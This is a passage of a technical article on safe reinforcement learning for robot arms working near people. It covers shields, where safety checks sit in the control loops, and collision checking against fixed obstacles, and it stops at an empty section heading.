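# Safe reinforcement learning for robot manipulation near humans: collision checks, safe action sampling and shielding during training

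## Background: reinforcement learning on a robot arm beside a person

Safe reinforcement learning for robot manipulation draws on machine learning and control engineering. It studies robot arms that learn a task by trial and error, and the software that keeps them from injuring anyone while they learn. Arms have learned to open doors, play table tennis and stack boxes this way. Trial and error could injure a person within reach, because the arm carries out some motions that nobody has checked. Researchers therefore put a *safety function* between the learned rule and the motors. This procedure tests an action or motion and may change it before the robot executes it.

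### The learning cycle

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. Sensors (or a simulator) deliver an observation of the current state $s$. The *policy*, which is the learned rule and usually a neural network, maps that observation to an action $a$. The robot carries out the action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number $r$ that scores the result. One decision and its execution make up one *RL step*, which for a robot arm might last 200 milliseconds. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return,

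$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The usual mathematical model of all this is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next given the action taken.

An RL *episode* is a series of steps that make up one attempt at the task. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) uses a simulated task in which a six-joint arm stands on a desk where a person, animated from motion-capture recordings, is working. The arm starts from a fixed position and has to reach a random goal position. The episode ends when the arm reaches the goal, collides with something, or runs out of steps, and the simulator then returns it to the start. The reward is 0 for reaching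 the goal and −1 otherwise, so quick arrivals score best. The policy receives the joint positions and speeds, the goal, the position of the arm's tip, and the positions of the person's wrists and head relative to that tip.

At the start of training, the network's weights are random and its output is useless. For the first stretch, Thumm and Althoff drew actions at random instead of using the network, to collect varied experience. Some randomness remains afterwards, because a policy that only repeats what has worked so far never finds anything better. Trying actions at random in this way is called *exploration*, and it causes most of the safety problems when a robot arm trains beside a person.

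Many algorithms store each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it, so they can use one robot motion for many updates. This requires an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions the current policy would not choose. *On-policy* algorithms update the policy using experience collected by its latest version, then discard that experience.

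Soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) recur in the literature on safe robot arms. SAC is off-policy and maximises the sum of $r + \alpha \mathcal{H}$, where $r$ is the reward, the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the policy's choices are, and $\alpha$ weights the entropy. PPO is on-policy and limits how far each update can move the policy. The difference between off-policy and on-policy learning starts to matter once a safety function is in place, because the robot may then execute a different action from the one the policy chose. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that off-policy algorithms, unlike on-policy ones, are designed to learn from such data.

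Thumm and Althoff used SAC with hindsight experience replay. Early in training, the arm rarely reaches a random goal, so the replay buffer contains almost no successes. For each recorded step, they added four copies in which a state the arm reached later in the episode replaced the original goal. This turns failed attempts at one goal into successful attempts at another.

### The arm and its actions

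A typical industrial arm is a chain of rigid links with six rotating joints. The angles of these joints are called the *joint positions*. Together they form a configuration, which is a point in a six-dimensional *configuration space* and determines where every link is. The tool at the tip of the arm, such as a gripper, welding gun or spray nozzle, is called the *end effector*.

Straightforward geometry gives the gripper's position from the six joint angles. *Inverse kinematics* is the reverse calculation, from a desired gripper position to joint angles that put it there. It often has several answers, because an arm can usually hold its gripper in the same place with the elbow high or low. The choice matters for safety because the elbow can hit somebody too.

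An action is normally a small change of position. In Thumm and Althoff's set-up the policy outputs one number $a^n$ between −1 and 1 for each joint $n$, and the target angle for that joint is

$$q^n_{\text{target}} = q^n + a^n \, \Delta q_{\max} ,$$

with $q^n$ the current angle and $\Delta q_{\max}$ the largest change allowed per RL step. They recommend making $\Delta q_{\max}$ at least as large as the joint's top speed times the length of the step. A joint that can turn at 1 radian per second covers 0.2 radians in 200 milliseconds, so a limit of 0.2 or more allows the next action to arrive before the arm has finished the last one. With a smaller limit the arm would come to rest after every action, since each planned motion ends in a standstill.

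Alternatively, the policy can choose how the gripper moves, and inverse kinematics can compute the joint angles. In *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for robots working with people, Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) did this with four numbers per action. Three set the change in gripper position, and the fourth opens or closes the gripper, which always points down. In their first experiments, joint-angle actions eventually performed about as well but needed many more RL steps.

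### Why trial and error is dangerous near people

Conventional robot safety depends heavily on predictable movement. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, notes in its technical manual that a robot's movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, and it lists unexpected movement first among the causes of contact injuries. In studies from Sweden and Japan cited in the manual, many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during programming, testing and adjustment. The speed limit is 250 millimetres per second while someone teaches a robot its motions by hand, because mistakes are likely at that stage.

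While a robot learns by reinforcement learning in the physical world, a person standing next to it cannot know what to expect. Its motions change with every update throughout training, and some are deliberately random.

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the arm hits a person does not prevent collisions during training, whatever the size of the penalty. A policy trained from scratch learns that a motion is bad by making it, so the penalty has no effect until the arm has collided. This is only wasteful in a simulator, but next to a real person it means the arm hits them.

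A collision penalty also allows the robot to risk a collision when doing so saves enough time. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, a route close past the person takes 20 steps with a 1% chance of contact, and a detour takes 40 steps with no chance of contact. With a collision penalty of 1,000, the short route has an expected total penalty of 20 + 10 = 30, which is better than the detour's 40. A collision penalty above 2,000 would make the detour better, but other tasks have different distances and collision probabilities. Thumm and Althoff reject reward shaping because no single setting balances safety and speed correctly in every situation.

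Krasowski and colleagues describe other ways reinforcement learning can fail. A hand-written reward can overlook a detail that the policy then exploits. A policy trained on a correct reward can still fail in situations unlike its training, or it may learn to move safely and ignore the task. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "safety as architecture, not as a penalty term" among the directions for the field, and work on robot arms beside people has roughly been following this approach.

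### How strong a guarantee

Krasowski and colleagues sort methods by the strength of what they promise: soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees.

**Soft constraints** put safety into the training objective and leave the policy free to try anything. Collision penalties belong here. So does *constrained reinforcement learning*, which keeps a separate account for harm. Each step yields a reward and also a cost $c$, and training looks for the policy that solves

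$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \beta ,$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected total cost and $\beta$ a threshold the designer picks; *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses this form and mentions variants that limit the worst outcomes in place of the average. Keeping the accounts apart is a real improvement, because nobody has to guess how many seconds of work a collision is worth. But the limit applies to an average. As *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out, it holds over many episodes and forbids no individual violation. If a collision costs 1 and $\beta$ is 0.01, then, discounting aside, a policy that hits someone once in a hundred episodes satisfies the constraint.

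Setting $\beta$ to zero rules out violations in principle, since a cost that is never negative can only average zero if violations practically never happen. But the algorithm still has to find such a policy, and without a model it estimates the cost from violations it has experienced. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes an algorithm for this strict case, reports that existing methods either keep violating the constraint or become safe but hardly do the task. The main advantage of soft constraints is that they need no model of the robot or its surroundings, and they are a sensible choice where a mistake breaks nothing important.

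**Probabilistic guarantees** bound the chance of harm. These methods use a probabilistic model, often fitted to data, to rule out actions that are too likely to be unsafe, so they will occasionally allow a dangerous one. They suit cases where measurement errors or disturbances have no firm upper limit. *X-Safe* (2026) is a current example for robot arms, but its guarantee of collision avoidance is for quasi-static environments, where almost nothing moves, so it does not cover an arm beside a person at work.

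**Hard guarantees** cover every action the robot executes, both during and after training. Krasowski and colleagues call reinforcement learning with such guarantees *provably safe*. They describe the safety function as a test $\varphi(s,a)$ that returns 1 if it can verify that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. To pass, an action must lead only to safe states, whatever happens, and each of those states must also have at least one action that passes. By induction, a robot that starts in a state with a verified action always has one available. For an arm, that action is usually to brake. The test may reject a harmless action, but it must never pass a harmful one.

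A hard safety guarantee holds only if the model covers every behaviour of the real system that matters for safety. The model can be crude. It doesn't have to predict where a person's hand will go, as long as it includes every place the hand could go. Thumm and Althoff assume that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from an ISO standard, and that sensors locate the body within a known error. Their proof doesn't cover someone who lunges faster than that or whose arm the cameras lose. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, calls this dependence on strong assumptions the fundamental bottleneck of formal methods, which seems right.

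It also means safe under some definition of harm. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often do not count violations that others cause and the robot cannot avoid. Under such a definition, a person walking into a stationary arm is a collision but not a safety violation by the robot.

### Two safety modes for shared work

Industrial safety rules defined acceptable robot behaviour near people before robots used learning. One relevant mode is *speed and separation monitoring*, in which sensors detect an approaching person and the robot stops before that person can reach it. The robot may resume once the person has moved away.

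In *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch a person while it moves if the contact force and pressure are too low to injure them. The arm can meet that condition by being light and slow, or through a control system that limits its speed and force.

The two modes combine well. OSHA describes it as common for a robot to run fast while nobody is near and slow to a permissible contact speed when someone comes close. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the international standard for industrial robots, includes both modes in its February 2025 edition. That edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can qualify as collaborative. This is sensible, since an arm that moves gently can still cut someone if its gripper holds a blade.

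### Where shielding came from

The term *shield*, meaning a safety function that lets only verified behaviour through, comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a shield to a running system. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues later applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

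Their method needs a safety rule in temporal logic (a notation for statements such as "always" and "in the next step") and a rough finite model of the environment. From these it builds a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves, and it computes in advance every state from which the system can stay safe forever. The shield blocks only the actions that could lead out of that set. It can act before the policy and give it a list of safe actions, or act after the policy and correct unsafe choices.

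One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to 2 litres flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An arm near a person poses the same kind of problem because it keeps moving for some distance after it starts to brake.

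The method is harder to apply to a robot arm. The game for this one tank already has 602 states, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that the computation needed to build such a shield grows exponentially with the number of discrete states. Dividing each of six joint angles into just ten values gives a million configurations, and adding ten speeds per joint gives a trillion states, before the person is included. A model much coarser than the world, which Alshiekh and colleagues would allow, would have fewer states, but when an arm and a hand are centimetres apart, a shield using coarse cells could do little except stop the arm whenever anyone came near. Continuous actions are another obstacle, because a shield cannot check infinitely many actions one by one.

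Thumm and Althoff also object that provably safe methods for Atari games, grid worlds and board games rely on a deterministic environment. The objection is not quite fair to the water tank, where the shield allows for uncertain inflow, but it does apply to methods that need to know exactly what happens next, because nobody knows exactly what a person will do. The closest earlier work they found handled continuous actions but only stationary obstacles. Only three of the 47 provably safe works in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues concerned robot arms.

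Thumm and Althoff describe their own solution as the first provably safe control of an arm by deep reinforcement learning in human environments. While the arm is moving, their shield repeatedly recomputes all the space the person and the arm could occupy before the arm can stop, instead of computing everything in advance. Each calculation has to cover only a short time ahead, but it has to run often. In their example, it runs 250 times a second, while the policy makes five decisions a second.

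## Deciding which safety check runs in which loop

A safety check can run in the *outer loop*, the learning cycle in which the policy chooses one action per RL step, or in the *inner loop*, the much faster cycle within each step that runs the joint controller and, in a simulator, the physics. An outer-loop check tests an action before the arm starts it, while an inner-loop check can still change the motion partway through.

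### One RL step in human-robot gym

Human-robot gym has a place for a safety function in each loop. For a policy that moves the gripper, Thumm and colleagues give this order:

1. The policy outputs a change in gripper position.
2. Inverse kinematics converts the new gripper position into target joint angles.
3. The outer-loop check tests whether the arm, at those angles, would hit itself or its fixed surroundings. If so, the program draws random actions until one passes.
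4. The inner loop runs $L$ times. In each pass the shield computes the next safe joint position, the joint controller turns that into motor torques, the physics simulator (MuJoCo) advances by one fixed step, and the program measures where the person is.
5. The environment returns an observation and a reward.

In each loop iteration, the shield tests one time step of the intended motion followed by a complete braking motion. If the test fails, the arm follows the last braking motion that passed.

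The experiments used $L = 25$, and Thumm and colleagues report that training with $L = 50$ performed similarly. With their example RL step of 200 milliseconds, these values give one pass every 8 and every 4 milliseconds, respectively. Thumm and colleagues have since moved the software to newer simulation libraries, which they warn will probably affect training performance. They keep the old version in a separate branch for reproducing the published results.

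### How far a person can move between checks

One check per RL step can be enough for a table or the arm's own links, because the designer knows their geometry in advance and it doesn't change during the step. But a person can start moving just after a check passes.

Suppose the next check comes a time $T$ later. If that check fails, the arm brakes and needs a further time $t_b$ to stop. The earlier check therefore has to allow for everything the person might do during $T + t_b$. For a person who moves no faster than $v$, that is a distance of

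$$d = v\,(T + t_b).$$

Thumm and Althoff's limit for $v$ is 2 metres per second. A hand at that speed covers 0.4 metres in a 200-millisecond RL step and 8 millimetres in a 4-millisecond shield step, so

$$d_{\text{outer}} = 0.4\ \text{m} + (2\ \text{m/s})\,t_b , \qquad d_{\text{inner}} = 0.008\ \text{m} + (2\ \text{m/s})\,t_b .$$

Ignoring measurement error, the arm's planned motion passes the check only if everyone is at least $d$ away from it. Otherwise, the arm has to stop or do something else. Checking in the inner loop shortens $d$ by 39.2 centimetres regardless of braking time, so the proportional reduction is smaller for an arm that brakes slowly. If braking takes at least as long as an RL step, faster checking removes less than half of $d$.

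The arm's own movement adds to the difference. An outer-loop check has to ensure that the arm's whole path is clear, both during the action and while braking. A joint turning at 2 radians per second, the top speed in Thumm and Althoff's simulation, turns 0.4 radians in one RL step. If the gripper is 0.8 metres from that joint, it moves about 32 centimetres in that time, compared with about 6 millimetres in one shield step.

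These distances are slightly too short for the inner loop. Thumm and Althoff's shield calculates one step ahead because the arm is executing the current step while the calculation runs. The person's share is therefore closer to 16 millimetres than 8, which is still small compared with 40 centimetres.

The formula may also explain why $L = 25$ and $L = 50$ performed alike. Doubling the number of checks, from one every 8 milliseconds to one every 4, reduces $d$ by only 8 millimetres. Nearly all of the benefit comes from making the interval between checks much shorter than an RL step, and after that $d$ depends mostly on the braking time.

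Thumm and Althoff tried running their unshielded policy at 50 and at 250 decisions a second, and neither rate improved training. The higher rate would allow a single loop, but its failure to help is not very surprising, since their longest episode of 100 RL steps, or 20 seconds, would become 5,000 decisions. Random exploration also works badly at that rate because each 4-millisecond random movement tends to cancel the one before.

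### Both checks in the outer loop

Putting both checks in the outer loop needs the least computation. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) split each motion into short time intervals and test every interval for a collision. If an action lasts $L$ intervals and braking takes $F$, checking the whole action once tests $L + F$ intervals. A shield that runs at every interval tests $L(1 + F)$ in the same RL step.

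Training is also simpler because any replacement happens before the arm moves. The program knows both the action the policy proposed and the one the arm will execute, and can store either. The arm then completes its action without interruption.

The drawback is excessive caution, and the robot typically freezes whenever somebody is near. When a person is within 40 centimetres plus the braking allowance, nearly every action fails the check except those that move the robot away. This happens even if the person is standing still, because the check allows for a sudden lunge. Random replacement can find a retreat, but not a way to work beside someone who stays there. Thumm and colleagues give this as their reason for protecting people in the inner loop of human-robot gym.

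Some recent systems check once per decision, and they avoid freezing partly by considering fewer of the actions people might take. *SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates three carriers moving a shared load through gates and corridors. A filter corrects each high-level action once, before a separate controller turns it into whole-body movement. The filter uses a *control barrier function*, a formula that limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe region, and picks the action closest to the proposed one that respects this limit. If one carrier is a person, the filter treats that person's measured action as fixed for the step and does not allow for other actions the person could take.

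That gives up the hard guarantee. In the simulations, the filter cut steps with collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, and Li and colleagues say the remaining collisions are consistent with a filter that relies on a one-step prediction. Success fell from 67.3% to 59.3%, and the carriers dropped the load in 37.4% of runs, up from 16.0%. Training methods that took the filter into account raised success to 71.0%. This means much of the decline in success came from how the policies had learned to work with the filter.

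A slow sensor can also make a faster check pointless. *SAFTER* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose policy and safety filter both run 10 times a second, while a lower-level movement controller runs 50 times a second. The robot's laser scanner also updates 10 times a second, so a filter running at the controller's rate would mostly recheck old measurements. A person moving at 2 metres per second would cover 20 centimetres between scans, which is two thirds of the robot's 30-centimetre safety distance.

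### Both checks in the inner loop

Running every check in the inner loop solves the freezing problem as far as braking time allows, but it takes more computing. Thumm and Althoff's shield averages 0.5 milliseconds per verification, so 50 verifications take 25 milliseconds per RL step, an eighth of the time available. That is acceptable for checks against people, because they move, but repeating the check for a stationary table mostly recomputes the same answer.

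The larger problem is that an inner-loop shield brakes when a check for a fixed obstacle fails. Braking makes sense for a person, who will probably move out of the way, but a table will still be there after the arm stops. The rest of the RL step is wasted, and the arm stays blocked until the policy happens to choose a different direction. This would happen often with a policy that starts out random. For fixed obstacles, it is better to replace the action before it starts.

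One argument for checking fixed obstacles in the inner loop, though, is that robots don't always follow the commanded motion accurately. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, placed safety filters before and after a learned policy that makes a humanoid follow a reference motion. In one simulated test, the robot made a karate chop towards a table. A filter on the reference motion kept the planned hand position clear of the table, but the hand overshot and broke the safety limit. A filter on the policy's low-level output kept the hand safe whether or not the reference was safe. Using both filters was marginally more cautious. Filtering the reference also failed when the robot crossed its arms, because the robot collided with itself while following a reference that was free of self-collision.

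An industrial arm with a stiff joint controller should follow its targets more closely than a humanoid balancing on two feet. Even so, the result implies that a table check run once per RL step needs a margin at least as large as the worst tracking error. If that error can't be bounded, the check should run in a control loop closer to the motors. Morton and colleagues show that this is feasible, with a filter that can run more than 1,000 times a second.

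For the policy, an inner-loop intervention resembles a change in the physics. The policy outputs an action, and 200 milliseconds later the arm has moved less than expected. The same action in the same observed state may work next time if the person holds still. Unless the environment also reports the intervention, the policy can learn from it only indirectly, through the next observation and the reward.

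The typical fault here is repeated braking within one action. When a check fails, the arm starts to brake. A few milliseconds later the check passes because the person has moved slightly or the arm has slowed enough, and the arm speeds up until the check fails again. If someone stays near the edge of the safe distance, this can repeat for the whole RL step. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff note that sudden braking can be uncomfortable for people and hard on the robot, and that recovering from a full stop takes time.

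A check that runs at every control step can run outside the environment. *SPARK* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety toolkit for humanoids in which a safety module next to the policy adjusts each control action before passing it to the simulator or the real robot. This makes it easy to swap safety methods and lets a program outside the environment record every correction. Human-robot gym hides the corrections inside the environment's step function, but this lets any learning algorithm that fits the standard interface use the shield unchanged.

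### Splitting the checks

Human-robot gym separates its safety checks so that it can choose a new action to avoid the table and brake to avoid the person. It spends extra computing only on the check for the person, who can move within an RL step. With the shield running throughout, training on ten processor cores took 17.61 seconds per thousand RL steps. If each step lasts 200 milliseconds, that is about 11 times faster than real time.

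The split works because the shield slows the arm along its planned path. If the outer-loop check has approved that path, the arm can stop anywhere on it without hitting the table. A shield that pushed the arm sideways to avoid a person could push it into something else, because the fixed-obstacle check would not cover the new path. Human-robot gym checks only the target angles in the outer loop, so it can miss collisions earlier on the path.

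Staying on the path also keeps the arm in positions covered by the policy's training, which helps at least those policies that learned without a shield. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two-speed arrangement for policies that imitate human demonstrations. On the real arm, the policy plans about every 200 milliseconds, while the safety check runs 1,000 times a second and takes 0.20 milliseconds each time. In a sorting task beside a person, the arm succeeded in 80% of trials with braking along the path and in 43% with a control barrier function, which often pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations had never covered and from which the policy had trouble recovering. Römer and colleagues also left speed out of the policy's observations so that slowing the arm would not produce unfamiliar inputs. A policy that trains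 with the shield from the start has less need of this, since its training already includes slowing down.

A problem also arose at the boundary between the loops. The policies output several actions at once, but earlier shields accepted one target at a time and planned a stop at each, so the arm either halted at every waypoint or skipped some. Joining the actions into one smooth trajectory before the shield checked it raised average success in three simulated tasks from 41% to 69% in the mode that forbids contact.

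Splitting the checks doesn't stop the repeated braking, because the fast check for people causes it whichever loop checks for the table. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff reduced the braking by checking for people in both loops. Before each action starts, an outer-loop check tests the entire action plus braking against everywhere the person could be. If the action fails, the program replaces it with a random action that passes or with a nearby safe one. If it finds no replacement, it uses a neutral action such as standing still. The inner-loop shield runs as before and provides the safety guarantee, so the outer-loop check can be less thorough. The version that looks for a nearby safe action checks only the gripper, to save time.

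The tests used a simulated arm that had to reach a target near a moving person. With the shield alone, the arm made emergency stops in 2.5% of RL steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. With the extra check, it made them in around 0.25% of steps. Performance did not fall with random replacement and fell only slightly with the nearby safe action. The check added little computing time, apart from occasional delays when the program could not find a replacement.

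This result also bears on how restrictive a once-per-step check is. The argument against such a check rests mainly on arithmetic, because Thumm and Althoff compared a shielded arm with an unshielded one and did not test a fast shield against a slow one. In the later experiment, every action had to pass a test covering the whole action or be replaced, and the arm still reached its targets. But an arm that only has to reach a point can often go around the person. In a handover, the arm has to reach the person's hand, so a check that keeps it 40 centimetres away would make the task impossible.

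### Checks that run only in training or only afterwards

If all the training happens in a simulator, nobody can get hurt, so the safety check could wait until the policy moves to a real robot. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) do this in ContactRL, which trains an arm to touch people gently. During training, contact forces reduce the reward. At deployment, they add a shield that limits the arm's kinetic energy. Without the shield, the policy had a 0.2% safety violation rate in simulation, which is low for a learned policy but still too high to leave the shield out.

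*CBF-RL* (2025) instead uses a filter to correct a humanoid's actions during simulated training, then runs the robot without it. The policy is meant to learn from the corrections, and the paper reports that it stays safe on its own. This could be a fair trade for a robot that might bump into a step, since removing the filter saves computing and avoids interruptions. Near a person, however, it replaces a hard guarantee with good test results, which are weak evidence of safety when the person moves in a way that training didn't include.

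## Checking a motion against fixed obstacles and the robot's own links

Each action is checked once for collisions with the table and between the arm's own links, using the ordinary collision checking that motion planners have relied on for decades. The check is harder for a learning robot because the policy can output any motion, and usually does so while the arm is still moving.

### Testing one configuration

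For a single set of joint angles, the procedure is:

1. Compute the position and orientation of every link from the joint angles. This calculation is called *forward kinematics*.
2. Place a simple shape around each link and each obstacle.
3. Leave out pairs of links that always touch, such as neighbours on the same joint.
4. Discard pairs that are clearly far apart, using a cheap test.
5. Compute the distance between the shapes in each remaining pair.
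6. Reject the configuration if any distance is smaller than a chosen margin.

Forward kinematics works outwards from the base. Take an arm that moves in a vertical plane, with its shoulder at height $h$, an upper arm of length $l_1$ and a forearm of length $l_2$. The shoulder and elbow angles $q_1$ and $q_2$ determine the position of the elbow and then of the wrist:

$$x_{\text{elbow}} = l_1 \cos q_1 , \qquad z_{\text{elbow}} = h + l_1 \sin q_1 ,$$

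$$x_{\text{wrist}} = x_{\text{elbow}} + l_2 \cos(q_1+q_2) , \qquad z_{\text{wrist}} = z_{\text{elbow}} + l_2 \sin(q_1+q_2) .$$

A six-joint arm needs the same calculation in three dimensions, with one matrix per joint.

The simple shapes are faster to check than the triangle meshes manufacturers use to describe a link's surface, because comparing two meshes takes many triangle tests (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning-Accelerated Narrow-Phase Collision Detection via Check Ordering for Sampling-Based Motion Planning*). Collision software therefore starts with a *broad phase*, which puts boxes around the objects and drops every pair whose boxes don't overlap. Only the remaining pairs go on to the detailed *narrow phase*.

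A *capsule*, which is a cylinder with half-spheres at both ends, suits a robot arm because most links are long and roughly round. It contains every point within a radius $r$ of a line segment, so comparing two capsules only takes the shortest distance between two segments. If one runs from $p_1$ to $p_2$ and the other from $p_3$ to $p_4$, that distance is

$$d = \min_{0 \le s,t \le 1} \left\| \, p_1 + s(p_2 - p_1) - p_3 - t(p_4 - p_3) \, \right\| ,$$

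and the pair passes if $d > r_A + r_B + m$, where $m$ is the margin.

Suppose the arm above stands on a column 40 cm high with a radius of 6 cm. The upper arm is 40 cm long, the forearm is 35 cm long, and both have a radius of 5 cm. A horizontal rail with a radius of 2 cm crosses the arm's plane 30 cm in front of the column and 10 cm above the table. The margin is 2 cm. The upper arm points straight forward, and the elbow folds the forearm back underneath it. The column and the upper arm are neighbours, as are the upper arm and the forearm, so the only pair of links left to test is the column and the forearm.

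| Pair | Distance needed | Elbow at −150° | Elbow at −135° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column and forearm | 13 cm | 9.7 cm, fails | 15.3 cm, passes |
| Forearm and rail | 9 cm | 21.0 cm, passes | 14.1 cm, passes |
| Upper arm and rail | 9 cm | 30.0 cm, passes | 30.0 cm, passes |

At −150° the forearm is well clear of the rail but overlaps the column by 1.3 cm, so the check rejects the configuration. Opening the elbow by 15° is enough for it to pass.

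### Choosing the shapes and the pairs

A finer set of shapes follows the link more closely but takes longer to test. *MR-SPITE* (Markowicz, Motes and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off for spheres, which are the fastest shape to test because only the distance between centres matters. Coarse models reject too many motions, while detailed ones need many more pair tests. *VAMP-MR* (Huang, Gao and Li, 2026) uses 59 spheres for a seven-joint Panda arm. *LARC* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fits eleven capsules around a six-joint arm and its gripper, with 1 mm of padding. Whatever shapes are used, they must together contain the whole link, because the check doesn't protect any part that sticks out.

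A base and six links make 21 pairs, six of which are neighbours. Some of the others can never collide because the joints don't bend far enough. The usual way to find them is to try random configurations and record which pairs touch. *A New Software Tool for Generating and Visualizing Robot Self-Collision Matrices* (Klein-Seetharaman and Rakita, 2025) describes a tool that tries 100,000 configurations and lets the user correct the result by hand. On three robots, skipping the pairs it listed as not needing a check cut the time for a self-collision check to 35–48% of the full time with one sphere per link, and to 76–84% with the most detailed shapes.

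### Testing the target or the whole path

Thumm and Althoff test only the configuration that the policy asks for, and none of those on the way to it.

Suppose an arm reaches straight out to 80 cm and turns about a vertical axis. A post with a radius of 2 cm stands 75 cm from the axis. The arm starts 0.2 radians to one side of the post, and the policy outputs a target 0.2 radians to the other side, a turn of 0.4 radians that the arm can complete in one RL step. At both ends of the turn, the centre line of the arm is 14.9 cm from the post's centre. The required distance is 9 cm, the sum of the post's radius, a link radius of 5 cm and a margin of 2 cm, so both configurations pass even though the arm would go through the post halfway between them.

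Testing only the target of a motion, and not the path to it, matters less in Thumm and Althoff's simulation, where the table is the only fixed obstacle. If an 80 cm arm hangs down and swings through 0.4 radians like a pendulum, its lowest point is only 1.6 cm below its end points, so a 2 cm margin is enough. The arm can dip further when several joints turn together, but a target-only test is still less likely to miss a collision with a flat surface than with a post, a shelf edge or the rim of a box. A missed collision in a simulator also only ends the episode, whereas on a real arm it may break the gripper.

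The human-robot gym workflow also tests only the target angles, but Thumm and colleagues, describing its safety tools, say that the desired trajectory is tested with the software library Pinocchio. Because these descriptions differ, anyone using the check around a shelf should read the code first. Pinocchio's documentation describes a function that tests all listed pairs at one configuration, with an option to stop at the first collision. To cover a trajectory, a program has to call such a function repeatedly, at an interval that someone has to choose.

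### Closing the gaps between samples

The choice depends on how far any part of the arm can move between two samples. Covic and Lacevic (2026), in *Online Generation of Collision-Free Trajectories in Dynamic Environments*, use the bound

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \, |\Delta q_i| ,$$

where $\Delta q_i$ is the change in joint angle $i$, and $r_i$ is the radius of a cylinder around that joint's axis that contains everything further along the arm. No point on the robot moves more than $L$.

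*ART-TEB* (2025) plans paths for mobile robots, but its collision rule works equally well for arms. The motion between two samples is free of collisions if $L$ is less than the sum of the clearances at the two samples. To hit something in between, the robot would have to move at least the first clearance to reach the obstacle and at least the second to get from there to the next sample. If every sample must have a clearance greater than $m$, keeping $L \le 2m$ therefore rules out collisions between samples. If the joints reverse between samples, $L$ must count the full distance they turn.

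For the arm and the post, $r$ is 0.8 metres and $m$ is 2 cm, so the samples may be 0.05 radians apart. A turn of 0.4 radians then needs nine samples, including both ends. If two more joints, with radii of 0.8 and 0.4 metres, also turn by 0.4 radians, $L$ for the whole action rises to 80 cm and the check needs 21 samples. For a pair of the robot's own links, only the joints between them count, because the others move both links together.

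Looser rules are common. Huang and colleagues space samples so that the joint changes between them add up to 0.1 radians, which can move an outstretched gripper by 8 cm. A collision up to 4 cm deep could then go undetected between two samples unless the margin covers it. *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026) sets the number of steps by dividing the largest movement of any key point on the arm by the capsule radius and rounding up. Capsules at neighbouring samples then overlap, so the arm cannot pass through a post undetected, though the check can still miss a graze. For a capsule with a 5 cm radius moving sideways, it misses at most 7 mm of overlap. The method also moves the key points in straight lines, although points on a turning link follow an arc. For a turn of 0.4 radians at a radius of 80 cm, the arc extends up to 1.6 cm beyond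 the straight line.

The alternative is to make the shapes bigger so that they cover the movement. *FACTO* (2026) mentions one older version, which wraps a convex hull around a link's positions at neighbouring samples. Feng and colleagues instead place each link's capsule where it is halfway through a time interval and enlarge its radius by

$$b = h \sum_{j} a_j \, \bar\omega_j ,$$

where $h$ is half the length of the interval, $\bar\omega_j$ is the highest speed of joint $j$ during it, and $a_j$ is the greatest distance from that joint's axis to any point of the capsule. If the enlarged capsule clears every obstacle by the margin, the link does so throughout the interval.

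The method begins with the whole motion as one interval and halves any interval that fails. For example, suppose an 80 cm arm turns at 2 radians per second for 200 milliseconds and always stays at least 12 cm from the nearest obstacle. The first test enlarges the capsule by 16 cm and fails. Each half needs only 8 cm plus the 1 cm margin, so both pass. A motion that really collides keeps failing however short the intervals become, and the program stops after nine rounds of halving.

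Feng and colleagues tried this on 160 simulated motions, half from a motion planner and half interpolated from start to goal. A separate check with the exact meshes, at 250 samples per second, found collisions in 21 motions, all of which the method rejected. The method also rejected 27 of the 139 motions in which the mesh check found no contact. Some of these may have passed within the 1 cm margin, and others failed because the capsules are fatter than the links or because the formula adds up the worst case for every joint. The median check took 82 milliseconds, compared with 801 milliseconds for testing all 512 of the shortest intervals. Both programs were in Python, and 82 milliseconds is still too slow if the outer loop has to try several actions per RL step.

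Markowicz and colleagues use enlarged shapes to speed up collision checks between robots that share a workspace. Each box encloses all the space a link occupies during a stretch of motion, and if two boxes don't overlap, the program skips the detailed tests for that stretch. With 16 robots, this made scans about seven times faster. However, they build the boxes from densely sampled configurations, so a box can miss space the link occupies between samples.

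### How fast the checks run

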